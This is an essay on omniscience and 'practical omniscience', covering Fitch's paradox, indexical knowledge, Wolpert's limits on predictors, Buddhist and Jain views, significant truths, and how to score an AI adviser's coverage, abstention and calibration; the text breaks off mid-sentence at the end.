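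This argument doesn't refute a being who knows everything. If S knows every truth, then no statement of the form "p, and S doesn't know that p" is true. The argument applies only if there is already some truth p that S doesn't know. In that case, S also can't know the truth "p, and S doesn't know that p."

It does, however, cause trouble for those who define omniscience as a supreme power to know. Suppose a being could know any truth but hasn't learned one of them, p. Then "p, and this being doesn't know that p" is true, and the being has no power to know it. So only a being that already knows every truth can have the power to know every truth. Defenders of the definition could exempt truths that stop being true when the being learns them. This seems a small concession, because the being can still learn p and then know that p was true yesterday and that it didn't know p then.

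The man with the tumour wants to know whether he has one, and his doctor can tell him. The only truth that Fitch's argument shows he cannot know is one that stops being true as soon as he learns that he has a tumour.

A being that knew everything would have to know that it hadn't overlooked anything. Bass imagines "hiders", beings who can conceal themselves perfectly from everyone else, and argues that nobody could know that none exist without knowing that they are impossible. He accepts that he hasn't shown hiders to be possible in the sense needed to refute omniscience.

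### The shopper with the torn sack

Fitch's argument shows that the man with the tumour cannot know something his doctor knows. There may also be things a person knows about himself that nobody else can know. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker every time Perry went round the counter, and eventually he realised that he was the shopper.

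Sider points out in *Perry on the Essential Indexical* that something about Perry's beliefs must have changed at that moment, because he stopped following the trail. But Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so it isn't obvious what he learned.

An example by the philosopher Norman Kretzmann, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, casts doubt on the suggestion that what Perry learned was that John Perry was making a mess. Jones is in hospital with amnesia. He can know that he is in hospital without knowing that Jones is. He could also read in a newspaper that Jones is in hospital and still not know that he himself is, if he is confused about both who and where he is. So "I am in hospital", as Jones thinks it, seems to differ from "Jones is in hospital". Kretzmann held that only Jones can know the former. An omniscient being would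 therefore have to be Jones, and by the same reasoning Perry and everyone else with any knowledge of themselves.

One reply is that there is only one proposition here and that Jones has a special way of grasping it. If so, an omniscient being can know the same proposition without grasping it in Jones's way. Another reply, from Edward Wierenga, treats "I am in hospital" as true from some perspectives and false from others, where a perspective ⟨x, t⟩ is a person x at a time t. He suggests changing the definition of omniscience, so that S is omniscient if two conditions hold for every proposition p and every perspective ⟨x, t⟩:

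- if p is true at ⟨x, t⟩, then S knows that p is true at ⟨x, t⟩;
- if S is at ⟨x, t⟩ and p is true there, then S knows p there.

A being that meets these conditions knows that "I am making a mess" was true for Perry that day in the supermarket. It doesn't believe "I am making a mess" itself, because that belief would be false. This seems a good answer to Kretzmann, since it is hard to see how someone's knowledge can be incomplete because they lack a belief that would be false if they held it. The answer is also compatible with the view that words like "I" and "now" do something special, which Perry (2022) still maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*.

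Knowledge of this kind can matter a great deal. Suppose the traveller with the perfect tidal almanac is halfway across the causeway and her watch has stopped. She knows that the causeway floods soon after five o'clock, but she doesn't know that it is five o'clock *now*, and she can't learn this from the almanac. Someone on the shore can help her by shouting "You need to get off now!", even though he has no access to her first-person knowledge. Another shopper could likewise have told Perry "It's you". An adviser only has to say the right thing to the right person at the right moment, because the listener turns "you" into "I".

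Some people want more from a knower than information. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks that omniscience entails omnisubjectivity, a perfect grasp of every conscious being's first-person perspective, which she attributes to God and compares to perfect empathy. A widow may want somebody to know what her grief is like, and may not be satisfied by somebody who knows only facts about it. If such understanding isn't a matter of knowing propositions, a being could answer all her questions and still lack it. Practical omniscience requires only answers, so it doesn't include this understanding.

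### A predictor inside the world it predicts

Laplace seems to have imagined his intelligence looking at the universe from outside. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, considers knowers who are part of the universe they are trying to know. For Wolpert, knowing something involves being able to answer questions about it. A rock on the moon gets warmer in sunlight, but it doesn't know that it is in sunlight, because it can't answer the question of whether it is.

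Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering the whole of space and time. Wolpert represents a knower, which he calls an inference device, by two functions on U. The set-up function X(u) gives the question that the device faces in history u, together with any relevant settings of its equipment. The conclusion function Y(u) gives its answer, yes or no. Since the device is part of the universe, the history fixes both of them. A third function Γ(u) gives the fact in question, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy at noon. The device *infers* Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a set-up x such that

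$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \big(Y(u) = \text{yes} \iff \Gamma(u) = \gamma\big) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } U$$

For each possible state of the sky, we can set up the device so that it is certain to answer correctly whether the sky will be in that state. Here is a universe with only three possible histories, adapted from one of Wolpert's examples.

| History | Question | Device's answer | Sky at noon |
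|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be cloudy? | Yes | Cloudy |
| b | Will it be clear? | No | Cloudy |
| c | Will it be cloudy? | No | Clear |

The device is right in every history, so it infers the state of the sky. Its answer in history b may be right only by accident, since for all we know it always answers "no" to that question. Wolpert's definition deliberately counts such answers, but even under this definition, no device can infer everything.

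To prove this, let Γ be the device's own answer, Y. To infer Γ, the device would need a set-up in which it answers "yes" exactly when it answers "no". In effect, we ask it, "Will your answer to this question be no?", which it can't answer correctly.

Wolpert shows that the same trick can look like an ordinary question about the future. Suppose different states of the universe at eleven o'clock always lead to different states at noon. Take all the noon states that result from Laplace thinking "yes" at eleven. At ten, ask him whether the universe will be outside this group at noon, and give him until eleven to decide. Either answer will be wrong, because the universe will be inside the group if he thinks "yes" at eleven and outside it if he thinks "no".

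Wolpert's assumptions are modest: the device's questions and answers are part of the history of the universe, it has to answer yes or no, each answer occurs in some history, and its answers must be guaranteed correct. He doesn't assume that the device has limited computing power, or that the universe is infinite, chaotic or quantum mechanical. Building a second device to answer the questions the first can't doesn't help, because the two together form a larger device that has its own unanswerable question.

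The theorem doesn't apply to a God outside the universe, or to Laplace's intelligence if it only observes. Even for a device inside the universe, the theorem is a weaker objection to omniscience than it first appears. When asked whether it is about to answer "no", the device gives a wrong answer, but a moment later it can observe which answer it gave, and a bystander might have known in advance. So no fact has to stay unknown to everyone, and few people will ever need the answer to such a question.

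Wolpert's second theorem is that two devices cannot each infer the other if any set-up of one is compatible with any set-up of the other. If we ask Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and ask Alice whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes", then Bob is right only if they are thinking the same thing, and Alice is right only if they aren't. At least one of them must be wrong. This means that in any group of such devices, at most one can infer all the others. Bob and Alice may still be right about each other most of the time, since the theorem only rules out both being guaranteed to be right. But people often want to know what somebody else will conclude, especially when that person is trying to work out the same thing about them.

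### Predictions that people hear

Suppose a forecaster has to tell Bea at noon whether she will drink tea or coffee at four, and Bea always drinks whichever he doesn't name. His prediction will be wrong even if he knows the position of every atom in her brain.

Bea doesn't need free will to do this. A lamp that switches off when it receives the message "on", and on when it receives "off", would defeat him just as well. Ismael notes in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that it is easy to show such devices are physically possible, and asks what would happen if a Laplacean intelligence had to reveal its predictions to one.

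Bea's choice can still be determined. If the forecaster is going to say "tea", she is going to have coffee, and a silent observer could know both. The forecaster could whisper to a friend, "I'm about to say tea, so she'll have coffee." He can know what Bea will drink, but he can't tell her without making it false. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the puzzle has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable, which is surely right for an observer who stays outside the situation. But keeping quiet isn't always enough for a forecaster inside it, because Bea can defy his prediction if she can work out what it is.

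Teachers have a similar problem when they announce a surprise test for some day next week. The pupils reason that it can't be on Friday, because if there has been no test by Thursday evening, they will expect it the next day. With Friday ruled out, the same reasoning rules out Thursday, and so on back to Monday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* says that D. J. O'Connor published the first response in 1948, arguing that the announcement defeats itself, though the teacher could have given a surprise test by not mentioning it.

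Most people are less contrary than Bea, and a forecaster can often allow for their reactions. Suppose a city announces each evening what share x of drivers will take the bridge tomorrow instead of the tunnel. Drivers dislike queues, so the share who actually take the bridge is 0.8 − 0.5x. If the city announces 60%, only 50% will take it. But if the city solves x = 0.8 − 0.5x and announces the answer, about 53%, the forecast will come true. At least one such forecast exists whenever the drivers' response varies smoothly with the announcement. Bea's response jumps from one drink to the other, so the forecaster can't find one for her. Wolpert rejects the claim that a prediction can never allow for the effect of someone learning it, and notes that the engineering theory of adaptive control refutes it.

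A forecast is sometimes useful because it prompts people to prevent what it predicts. If health officials predict 10,000 deaths from an epidemic and people stay at home in response, far fewer may die. But people needed to know how many would die if they carried on as usual, and the officials can answer that question truthfully however the public reacts.

This solution doesn't work for opponents. A footballer taking a penalty wants to know which way the goalkeeper will dive so that he can shoot the other way, and she wants to know which way he will shoot so that she can dive the same way. An adviser that could predict them both might be able to help either one, but it can't give both of them true answers that they then act on. If it tells him that she will dive left, he shoots right. If it then truthfully tells her that he will shoot right, she dives right, which makes what it told him false.

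Rival armies and companies ask questions of this kind and would pay a great deal for the answers. Full practical omniscience requires answering everybody's questions, so it is impossible if such opponents consult the same adviser. The adviser could truthfully tell the footballer and the goalkeeper that the chances are even, provided both then choose at random, but neither would learn anything that would help them win.

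## The case for counting only the knowledge that matters

Very few people would be disappointed if an adviser couldn't say which collections of truths its answers belong to. One could conclude that such truths shouldn't count, and that a being that knows what people need to know has all the knowledge worth having. Philosophers in India argued about this more than a thousand years ago.

### Insects and vultures

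The Indian dispute was about religious authority. The Mimamsa school of Hindu philosophy held that people learn their religious duty, or dharma, from the Vedas, scriptures it believed had no author. Buddhists learned theirs from the Buddha, a man, so they had to explain why anyone should trust him. According to *The Believers in Omniscience*, the Mimamsa philosopher Kumarila denied that a person could be omniscient about dharma but didn't object to somebody knowing everything else.

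Dharmakirti, a Buddhist logician of about the seventh century, discusses what makes someone an authority in the *Pramanavarttika*, a long work in verse on the sources of knowledge. Roger Jackson translates the verses in Dhaky and Jain's *Aspect of Jainology Part 3 Pandita Dalsukh Malvaniya*. An opponent claims that an authority is someone who perceives hidden things, and that nobody would strive to become one because nobody can prove that such people exist. Dharmakirti answers that we look for a knowledgeable teacher because we want to act on what he teaches and are afraid of being misled by an ignorant one. He concludes that we should check whether we can put the teacher's knowledge into practice. A teacher's knowledge of the number of insects in the world is no use to us, and if seeing great distances made someone an authority, "let us rely on vultures!" For Dharmakirti, an authority knows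 what to attain, what to avoid and how to do both, and needn't know everything.

His disciple Devendrabuddhi explained, in a gloss that Jackson quotes, that the things to avoid are suffering and its causes. Similarly, a patient choosing a surgeon wants to know whether his patients recover, and wouldn't be reassured to hear that he can name every river in Asia.

These verses don't go as far as the common summary of Dharmakirti's view, that the Buddha knows only what is relevant to liberation. As Jackson points out, Dharmakirti is defining an authority here, and he nowhere explicitly says that the Buddha is omniscient in any sense. He ridicules the spiritual value of knowing everything but doesn't argue that such knowledge is impossible. In his logical works, he uses "omniscient being" as an example of something whose existence ordinary experience can neither confirm nor rule out. So he gives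 a reason not to demand total omniscience from a teacher, but a teacher might still have it.

### Buddhists who wanted more

Later Buddhists claimed more knowledge for the Buddha. Prajnakaragupta, writing in the eighth century, assumed that the Buddha has knowledge in the highest degree. According to Jackson, he inferred that the Buddha must be right about the nature of everything, and read this conclusion back into Dharmakirti's proof that the Buddha is an authority. Jackson remarks that the later a commentator lived, the more likely he was to maintain that Dharmakirti hadn't meant what he said.

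*Apology for omniscience* (Saccone, 2023) summarises three ideas of omniscience that Sara McClintock, a scholar of Buddhist philosophy, finds in Buddhist writing. Dharmic omniscience is knowing everything relevant to liberation. Total omniscience is knowing everything that anyone could know. Capacity omniscience, which Buddhaghosa described, is the ability to know whatever one turns one's mind to. One Buddhist text compares it to fire, which people call all-burning because it can burn anything, although it doesn't burn everything at once.

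Saccone translates a defence of dharmic omniscience by the eighth-century philosopher Shubhagupta. Shubhagupta considers the objection that several religions claim their teacher perceived truths beyond the senses, but the teachers contradict one another, so they can't all have been omniscient. He replies that only the Buddha taught that there is no self, and that since this is true, only the Buddha was omniscient. Followers of the other teachers believed in selves, so they would hardly have accepted this. Limiting omniscience to the most important matters didn't make it easier to agree on who had it, because the teachers disagreed about those matters.

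Shubhagupta's contemporaries Shantarakshita and his disciple Kamalashila, both monks, offered a proof of a kind of omniscience that sounds much grander. It relies on the Buddhist doctrine of emptiness, that nothing exists independently with a nature of its own. *Knowing All through Knowing One* (McClintock 2000) reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. If someone meditates on a thing intensely, without interruption and for long enough, it will eventually appear as clearly as if it were in front of him. The stock example is a lovesick man thinking about a woman.
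2. A person can meditate in this way on the emptiness of all things, after first establishing by reasoning that all things are empty.
3. Emptiness doesn't exist apart from the things that are empty, so this person is also meditating on all things.
4. So all things can appear clearly to him at once.

Two critics, Samata and Yajnata, objected that someone who understands everything through one shared nature doesn't know the individual natures of things. Shantarakshita reworked their verse to reply that such a person knows exactly those individual natures. McClintock thinks the argument looks like a trick, because "all things" refers at the start to an image in the meditator's mind but by the end seems to refer to everything in the world. She doubts that Shantarakshita and Kamalashila meant the second sense, since Kamalashila says elsewhere that what appears clearly is only the meditator's own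 consciousness of emptiness.

Samata and Yajnata seem to be right. Another Buddhist philosopher, Chandrakirti, compared knowing the emptiness of everything to tasting one drop of seawater and learning that the whole sea is salty. But the taster doesn't learn how deep the sea is or where the fish are. Likewise, from the truth that everything is empty, we can deduce only that each thing is empty.

Elsewhere Shantarakshita claims that the omniscient being takes in everything knowable in a single moment. Kataoka's *A Post-Kumārila Argument about Omniscience* examines an objection from Mandana, an earlier Mimamsa philosopher. The objection is that there are infinitely many things to know, so if someone grasps them as a definite amount, they aren't infinite, and if he doesn't, knowing all of them is no different from knowing some. The Buddhist in Mandana's text replies that we can know things as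 they are without fixing how many there are. This is a good reply, and it resembles Plantinga's reply to Grim. For example, "Every whole number has a successor" is about all the whole numbers, even though there is no last one.

People might ask for more than Dharmakirti did because they want a teacher they can trust. If we could show that somebody knew everything, we could safely believe whatever he said. But as McClintock (2010) explains in *Omniscience and the Rhetoric of Reason*, Shantarakshita and Kamalashila accepted that only an omniscient being could verify another's omniscience, though they thought reason could still justify the doctrine. A student can test Dharmakirti's kind of teacher more directly, by following his method and seeing whether she suffers less.

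Jains believe that omniscience includes all knowledge, whether or not it is useful. They hold that every soul is omniscient by nature, but that karma, which they regard as a kind of matter, obscures its knowledge. A person who gets rid of this karma knows all substances with all their modes, meaning every condition that each of them is ever in. Jackson quotes a modern scholar, Singh, who thinks this suits the Jain belief that the universe is an integrated system whose relations are all equally real. On this view, it doesn't matter whether knowing the number of insects is useful, because the liberated soul doesn't gather facts for a purpose, just as a person with good eyesight sees more than the things she needs.

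### Grains of sand

The philosopher Ernest Sosa reached a conclusion similar to Dharmakirti's without any religious premises. In his essay *For the Love of Truth?* (2001), he imagines someone at the beach who scoops up a handful of sand and counts the grains. This person learns a truth that nobody knew before. If every truth were worth having for its own sake, this one would be worth at least a little, but that is hard to believe.

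Sosa suggests that we want true answers to the questions we ask, which doesn't commit us to wanting the answer to every question, just as a person can want the food she eats to be fresh without wanting to eat all fresh food. This account is incomplete, since somebody who never asked anything would satisfy the desire perfectly. We also need some idea of which questions are worth asking.

The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig defends the value of pointless truths. He argues that an ideal knower would know everything, so each truth contributes something to the ideal, even if we have better things to do than pursue it. The sand example doesn't refute him, because counting grains wastes an afternoon, and that alone could explain why it seems foolish. A fairer test is whether you would be better off if you learned the right number without any effort. Kvanvig has to say yes, very slightly. I doubt that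 intuition can settle this, but nothing practical depends on it. Even if he is right, a person can have every answer she needs without knowing how many grains there were.

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argues in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that science aims at significant truths. There are endless truths about any room, such as the distance between each pair of objects in it, and hardly any of them are worth finding out.

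Kitcher compares science to mapmaking. The London Underground map leaves out hills and distorts distances, while a geological map of London may leave out the stations. Both are excellent maps, and neither is an unfinished version of a perfect map for every purpose. Similarly, Kitcher thinks that no list of significant truths is correct for all people at all times. Which truths are significant depends on people's practical needs and curiosity. An obscure fact about a sheep's egg cell can matter because it helps to explain how cells become specialised, and therefore how an embryo develops, which many people want to understand.

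Some philosophers think the fundamental laws of nature would be worth knowing regardless of anyone's interests. This disagreement makes little difference to practical omniscience, because plenty of people are interested in them. It matters much more that Kitcher includes curiosity, because if only useful knowledge counted, an adviser could meet the practical ideal without knowing anything about how the universe began.

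### When an answer is good enough

Sosa and Kitcher ask which questions deserve an answer. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon explained why people reasonably stop looking before they have the best possible answer. Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that people choose the best of all their options. Simon replied that nobody can survey them all, so people decide what would be acceptable and take the first option that meets that standard. He called this satisficing. He and James March compared it to searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with, rather than the sharpest one.

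Suppose a woman is selling her house, and each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000. If she takes the first offer of at least £280,000, she will need five offers on average, and her average price will be £290,000. If she holds out for at least £299,000, she will have to wait for twenty times as many offers, 100 on average, and her average price will be £299,500, which is £9,500 more.

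The seller still needs a way to choose £280,000. If she sets it by weighing higher prices against the cost of waiting, she is optimising after all, and she needs to know even more than before. Simon's answer is that people raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when they aren't. A seller can do this without a theory of the housing market, but after a run of bad offers, she may learn to accept too little.

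What counts as good enough also depends on what would happen if the answer were wrong. Some philosophers go further and claim that the stakes affect whether a person *knows* the answer. *Pragmatic Encroachment* (Eaton, 2018) defines the view of that name as the claim that two people with the same beliefs and evidence can differ in whether they know a given truth, because their practical situations differ.

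In the standard example, Ann and Carol each see a long queue at the bank on Friday and consider coming back on Saturday. They have the same evidence that the bank opens on Saturdays, which makes each of them 99% sure, and they are right. If the bank turned out to be closed, Ann would lose £20, but Carol would miss a payment and lose £10,000. Ann says, "I know it's open tomorrow." Carol says, "I don't know that it is." Both seem to be speaking the truth.

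Let p be the probability that the bank is open on Saturday, L the loss if it is closed, and q the cost of queuing today. Coming back on Saturday is at least as good as queuing if

$$(1-p)L \le q, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p \ge 1-\frac{q}{L}$$

If queuing costs £10 worth of time and annoyance, Ann needs to be only 50% sure, while Carol needs to be 99.9% sure. Ann's evidence is therefore good enough to act on, but Carol's isn't. A popular version of pragmatic encroachment says that knowledge requires evidence that is good enough to act on, so Ann knows that the bank will be open and Carol doesn't.

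The two main alternatives are strict invariantism, which holds that either Ann or Carol has said something false, and contextualism, which holds that both can be right because "know" has a more demanding meaning when Carol uses it, much as "tall" does when applied to basketball players.

Eaton argues that the popular version of pragmatic encroachment has several implausible consequences. One is that a tiny bet can greatly raise the amount of evidence that knowledge requires. Suppose a stranger offers Ann a penny if the bank is open on Saturday, in return for her promise to pay him £10 if it is closed. She shouldn't accept unless she is about 99.9% sure. So the offer seems to destroy her knowledge that the bank is open, even though she can decline it.

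Another consequence is that a person can come to know something by getting evidence against it. For example, Carol might receive a letter saying that a few branches are closing on Saturdays, and that all payments are therefore due a week later. The letter lowers her confidence that her branch will be open to 98%, but it also leaves her with only £20 to lose, so she now counts as knowing that it will be open.

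Eaton also argues that on this view it takes much stronger evidence to know that atheism is true than to know that Christianity is. The reason is that, in Pascal's wager, a mistaken atheist could lose an infinite reward.

These are good reasons to doubt the theory, but practical omniscience doesn't depend on it. Everyone in this debate can agree that Carol should join the queue. She needs a more reliable answer than Ann does, whether or not we call what she already has "knowledge". An adviser's answer can therefore be reliable enough for one person but not for another who asks the same question.

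### Knowledge that became useful later

In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory, and that it seemed unlikely anyone would for many years. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a method of encryption based on number theory. An adviser that had learned only what seemed useful in Hardy's time could not have explained how the method works.

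Here is a tiny version. The recipient picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send her the message 4, we calculate 4³ = 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. She uses her secret number, 7, to calculate 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which is the message. A theorem Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century guarantees that this works. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily calculate the secret number, so the method would be useless if large numbers were easy to factor.

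Kitcher could reply that Euler and Hardy were curious about number theory, so it mattered long before it was useful. This reply works for number theory, but other facts become important without anyone having been curious about them first.

A better reply is that practical omniscience is the ability to answer questions when people ask them. The adviser doesn't need to have learned number theory in 1940 if it can work out the relevant theorems quickly enough when somebody needs them in 1977, since they follow from the axioms at any date.

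Observations often can't wait. Dharmakirti's own example of a useless fact shows this rather well. In 2017 Caspar Hallmann and colleagues reported that the total weight of flying insects caught in German nature reserves had fallen by more than 75% in 27 years. Farmers and conservationists care about this because insects pollinate crops and feed birds. The researchers could measure the decline only because members of an entomological society had been setting traps since 1989. Nobody can go back and weigh the insects that were flying that summer. (Dharmakirti could fairly reply that this still doesn't free anyone from suffering, or at least not in the way he had in mind.)

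An adviser that records only what people care about today will probably fail to answer some of the questions they ask later, so it should also record many things that seem unimportant. This is a good reason to collect facts widely, but it doesn't follow that anyone needs all of them.

### Deciding what to ignore

It may seem impossible to tell which truths matter without already knowing the others, since a fact's importance depends on what it is connected to. The *Acharanga Sutra*, an early Jain scripture, says that whoever knows one thing knows everything, and whoever knows everything knows one thing. If that were right, no one could know only what matters.

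We can often tell whether a question matters without knowing its answer. A doctor choosing between two drugs will prescribe one if the patient's potassium is high and the other if it is low, so she orders a blood test. She doesn't count the patient's hairs, because the number wouldn't change her choice.

This relies on her beliefs about what affects what, which may be wrong. Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, and would have seen little point in looking for bacteria. In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren grew a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, from patients' stomachs. It turned out to cause a large share of ulcers, which antibiotics usually cure, so the doctors had been overlooking one of the most important facts about the disease.

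Ulcer patients had always wanted to know what would cure them. In 1975, an adviser with practical omniscience would have told many of them to take antibiotics, even if no patient or doctor had ever thought to ask about bacteria. Such an adviser needs to know only the facts that bear on people's questions, whether or not anyone has noticed the connection.

The objection therefore shows that practical omniscience is hard to aim for and hard to verify, not that it is incoherent. Someone deciding what to study has to rely on her present theories about what is relevant, and so does anyone checking an adviser's answers. Even Dharmakirti's teacher, who claims to know how suffering arises, has to be right that he hasn't missed a cause.

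### Whose questions count

People disagree about what matters. A Jain monk and a cancer researcher would list very different questions as important. Kumarila and Dharmakirti agreed that dharma was the subject that mattered, but disagreed about who could know it.

The simplest rule is to count a question if anybody cares about it. If a child wants to know how many grains of sand are in her bucket, her question counts. Even under this generous rule, practical omniscience falls far short of total omniscience, since people will care about only finitely many questions.

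The rule also counts questions that other people would prefer nobody to answer. A burglar wants to know when a house will be empty, and an employer may want to know which applicants are planning to have children. An adviser with practical omniscience could answer these questions but wouldn't have to, because knowing enough to answer a question is separate from whether one should answer it. A good doctor, for example, knows her patients' secrets but doesn't reveal them.

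The generous rule doesn't help when there isn't enough time or money to answer everything, and there usually isn't. If we prioritize the questions that most people care about, we will neglect a disease that affects one person in a million, although those who have it may care about little else. We could give more weight to questions that people care about intensely, but then we need a way to compare one person's concerns with another's.

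Kitcher proposes an imaginary discussion among representatives of different points of view. They start with their own preferences about what to investigate, then revise them after learning what each line of research could achieve and what the other representatives need. They look for an agenda that everyone can accept, and vote if they can't find one. Kitcher prefers this to a poll of what people want now, which he thinks would lead to a tyranny of the ignorant. In the discussion, a representative who had never heard of a rare disease would at least have to listen to somebody who had it.

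This seems much fairer than counting heads, but nobody has ever held the discussion, so someone has to guess how it would turn out, which gives that person a lot of power. The representatives also need teachers, who must decide which facts are important enough to teach. Some disagreements would probably survive any amount of teaching because they are partly about moral questions that have no agreed answers.

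Whichever rule we choose, some of those affected can't ask questions. A newborn with a fever doesn't wonder what is causing it, but she needs somebody to find out.

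## How to define and measure knowing enough

Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying a system that answers doctors' questions, and the seller says that it knows enough. To test this claim, the hospital must first decide:

- which questions count;
- how much weight each question has;
- how large an error is tolerable;
- how soon the answer must come;
- how much the answer may cost.

There is no standard way to combine these decisions, so the following measure is this report's own construction. Call the set of questions Q, and the weight of each question $w_q$. Let $a_q$ be 1 if the system answers question q within the limits on error, time and cost, and 0 if it doesn't. The system's coverage is the weight of the questions it answers within those limits, divided by the total weight:

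$$C=\frac{\sum_{q\in Q} w_q\,a_q}{\sum_{q\in Q} w_q}$$

Full practical omniscience means a coverage of 1 when Q contains every question people care about. The hospital's own list of questions would be much shorter.

Machine learning researchers use "coverage" differently, to mean the share of questions a system attempts, whether or not it answers them correctly, as in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). We call that share the answer rate here.

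Suppose the hospital's list has 1,000 questions. 990 are routine and have a weight of 1 each. The other ten are grave and have a weight of 100 each, because a patient may die if the doctor doesn't get the answer. The system answers all the routine questions and five of the grave ones. By count, it scores 995/1,000, or 99.5%. By weight, it scores 1,490/1,990, or about 75%, because the grave questions make up only 1% of the list but about half of its weight.

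A tester who picks 50 questions at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten grave ones, and would then give the system a perfect score. She can avoid this by making a question's chance of selection proportional to its weight. Even then, no sample can prove that coverage is exactly 100%. A system with 99.9% coverage would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 3,000 questions drawn this way right in a row.

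### Where the weights come from

Some tests of AI systems already score both the number of tasks completed and their value. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as game development and architecture, along with the prices that professionals had charged for them. One score is the share of projects that an AI system completes at least as well as the professional did, and another is the total price of those projects. The average price was about $633, but the median was $200, so a system that could do only the cheaper half of the projects would score 50% by count but earn at most about a sixth of the $143,991 available.

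*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) chooses tasks more broadly, drawing on 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Its public set has five tasks per occupation, so a simple average gives every occupation the same weight, however many people work in it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the economic value of AI systems' work with the energy they use, instead weights each occupation by its sector's share of GDP and its own share of that sector's jobs. It leaves wages out of the weights to avoid counting them twice, since they already affect the value it assigns to each task.

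Weighting questions by money is convenient because people keep records of it, but money is a poor guide to what they care about. It gives too little weight to questions about a newborn's fever, because the newborn has no money, and to the question of how the universe began, because hardly anyone earns a living from it.

### How the verdict can change

The hospital's system scored about 75%. If we leave the system unchanged but add a million sums like 3 + 8 to the list, each with a weight of 1, and the system can do them all, its coverage rises to 99.95%. If we instead add twenty questions about rare diseases, each with a weight of 100, and it can't answer any of them, its coverage falls to 37%.

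Changing the tolerated error can matter just as much. Suppose a forecaster's errors in predicting tomorrow's temperature follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C. About 87% of the forecasts are good enough if an error of up to 3°C is acceptable, but only about 38% are if the limit is 1°C.

Deadlines and cost limits can exclude correct answers. The proof that checkers is a draw took from 1989 to 2007, so it would miss any deadline shorter than 18 years. An aircraft manufacturer might spend a million pounds on computing to find out whether a wing design is safe, but nobody would spend that much to count the grains of sand in a child's bucket.

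A claim of 98% coverage therefore means little without the list, the weights and the limits. The hospital should set all three before testing, because a seller who could choose them afterwards could make almost any system look good.

### Wrong answers and no answers

A wrong answer and "I don't know" both add nothing to coverage, although the difference between them can matter a great deal. Suppose two systems each answer the 990 routine questions and five of the grave ones correctly. On the other five, one replies "I don't know" and the other gives confident wrong answers. Both have 75% coverage, but a doctor using the first system knows when to look elsewhere, while a doctor using the second may act on a wrong answer and kill a patient.

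*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a scoring rule that would separate them. The tester states a confidence threshold t in advance. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the system has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The system therefore does best by answering when it is more than t confident and abstaining when it is less confident than that. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, which seems to be a slip.) Most popular tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers, so a system loses nothing by guessing.

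With a threshold of 90%, the hospital's more cautious system still scores 75%. The other system loses 9 × 500 = 4,500 weighted points for its wrong answers, so its score falls to about −151%.

Ideally, the penalty would match the harm that a mistake would do. When deciding whether to queue at the bank on Friday, Ann needed to be 50% sure that it would open on Saturday, which gives a penalty of 1 point. Carol needed to be 99.9% sure, which gives a penalty of 999. Carol's penalty is about right, because a correct "yes" saves her £10 worth of queuing, while a wrong one costs her £10,000 instead of £10. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* considers such tailoring impractical for general tests, because the harm depends on the problem and on who is asking. It recommends stating a threshold openly, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

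We can't judge a system by its mistakes alone. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a model that refuses every question makes no mistakes but provides no answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the study of this trade-off to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for weighing errors against refusals to decide. Researchers now often plot the error rate on attempted questions against the share of questions answered.

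Suppose a system attempts 60 questions out of 100 on a cautious setting and gets 57 right. On a bolder setting, it attempts 90 and gets 72 right. The bolder setting has higher coverage, but its error rate is 20% instead of 5%. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 point, both settings score 54, because half of the 30 extra answers are right and half are wrong. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the cautious setting scores 30 and the bolder one scores −90.

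A system may decline to answer a question even when it knows the answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, considers whether the question is answerable, whether the model is confident, and whether answering would fit human values. A system that won't tell a burglar when a house will be empty may still know, so a tester would need to check another way, perhaps by having the owner ask.

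A system with a coverage of 1 gives no wrong answers, so the penalty matters only for systems with lower coverage. Calibration matters even at a coverage of 1, because many acceptable answers are probabilities. If a system tells a doctor that a shadow on a scan has a one-in-five chance of being cancer, the outcome for that patient can't show whether "one in five" was right. A tester has to collect many cases in which the system gave that answer and check whether about a fifth were cancer.

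Calibration is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Another gives 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated. But someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% will get wet on 30% of days if she follows the first forecaster, and on 7.5% if she follows the second.

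The second forecaster has more resolution, which means that his forecasts do more to separate rainy days from dry ones. A standard formula shows how the two properties combine:

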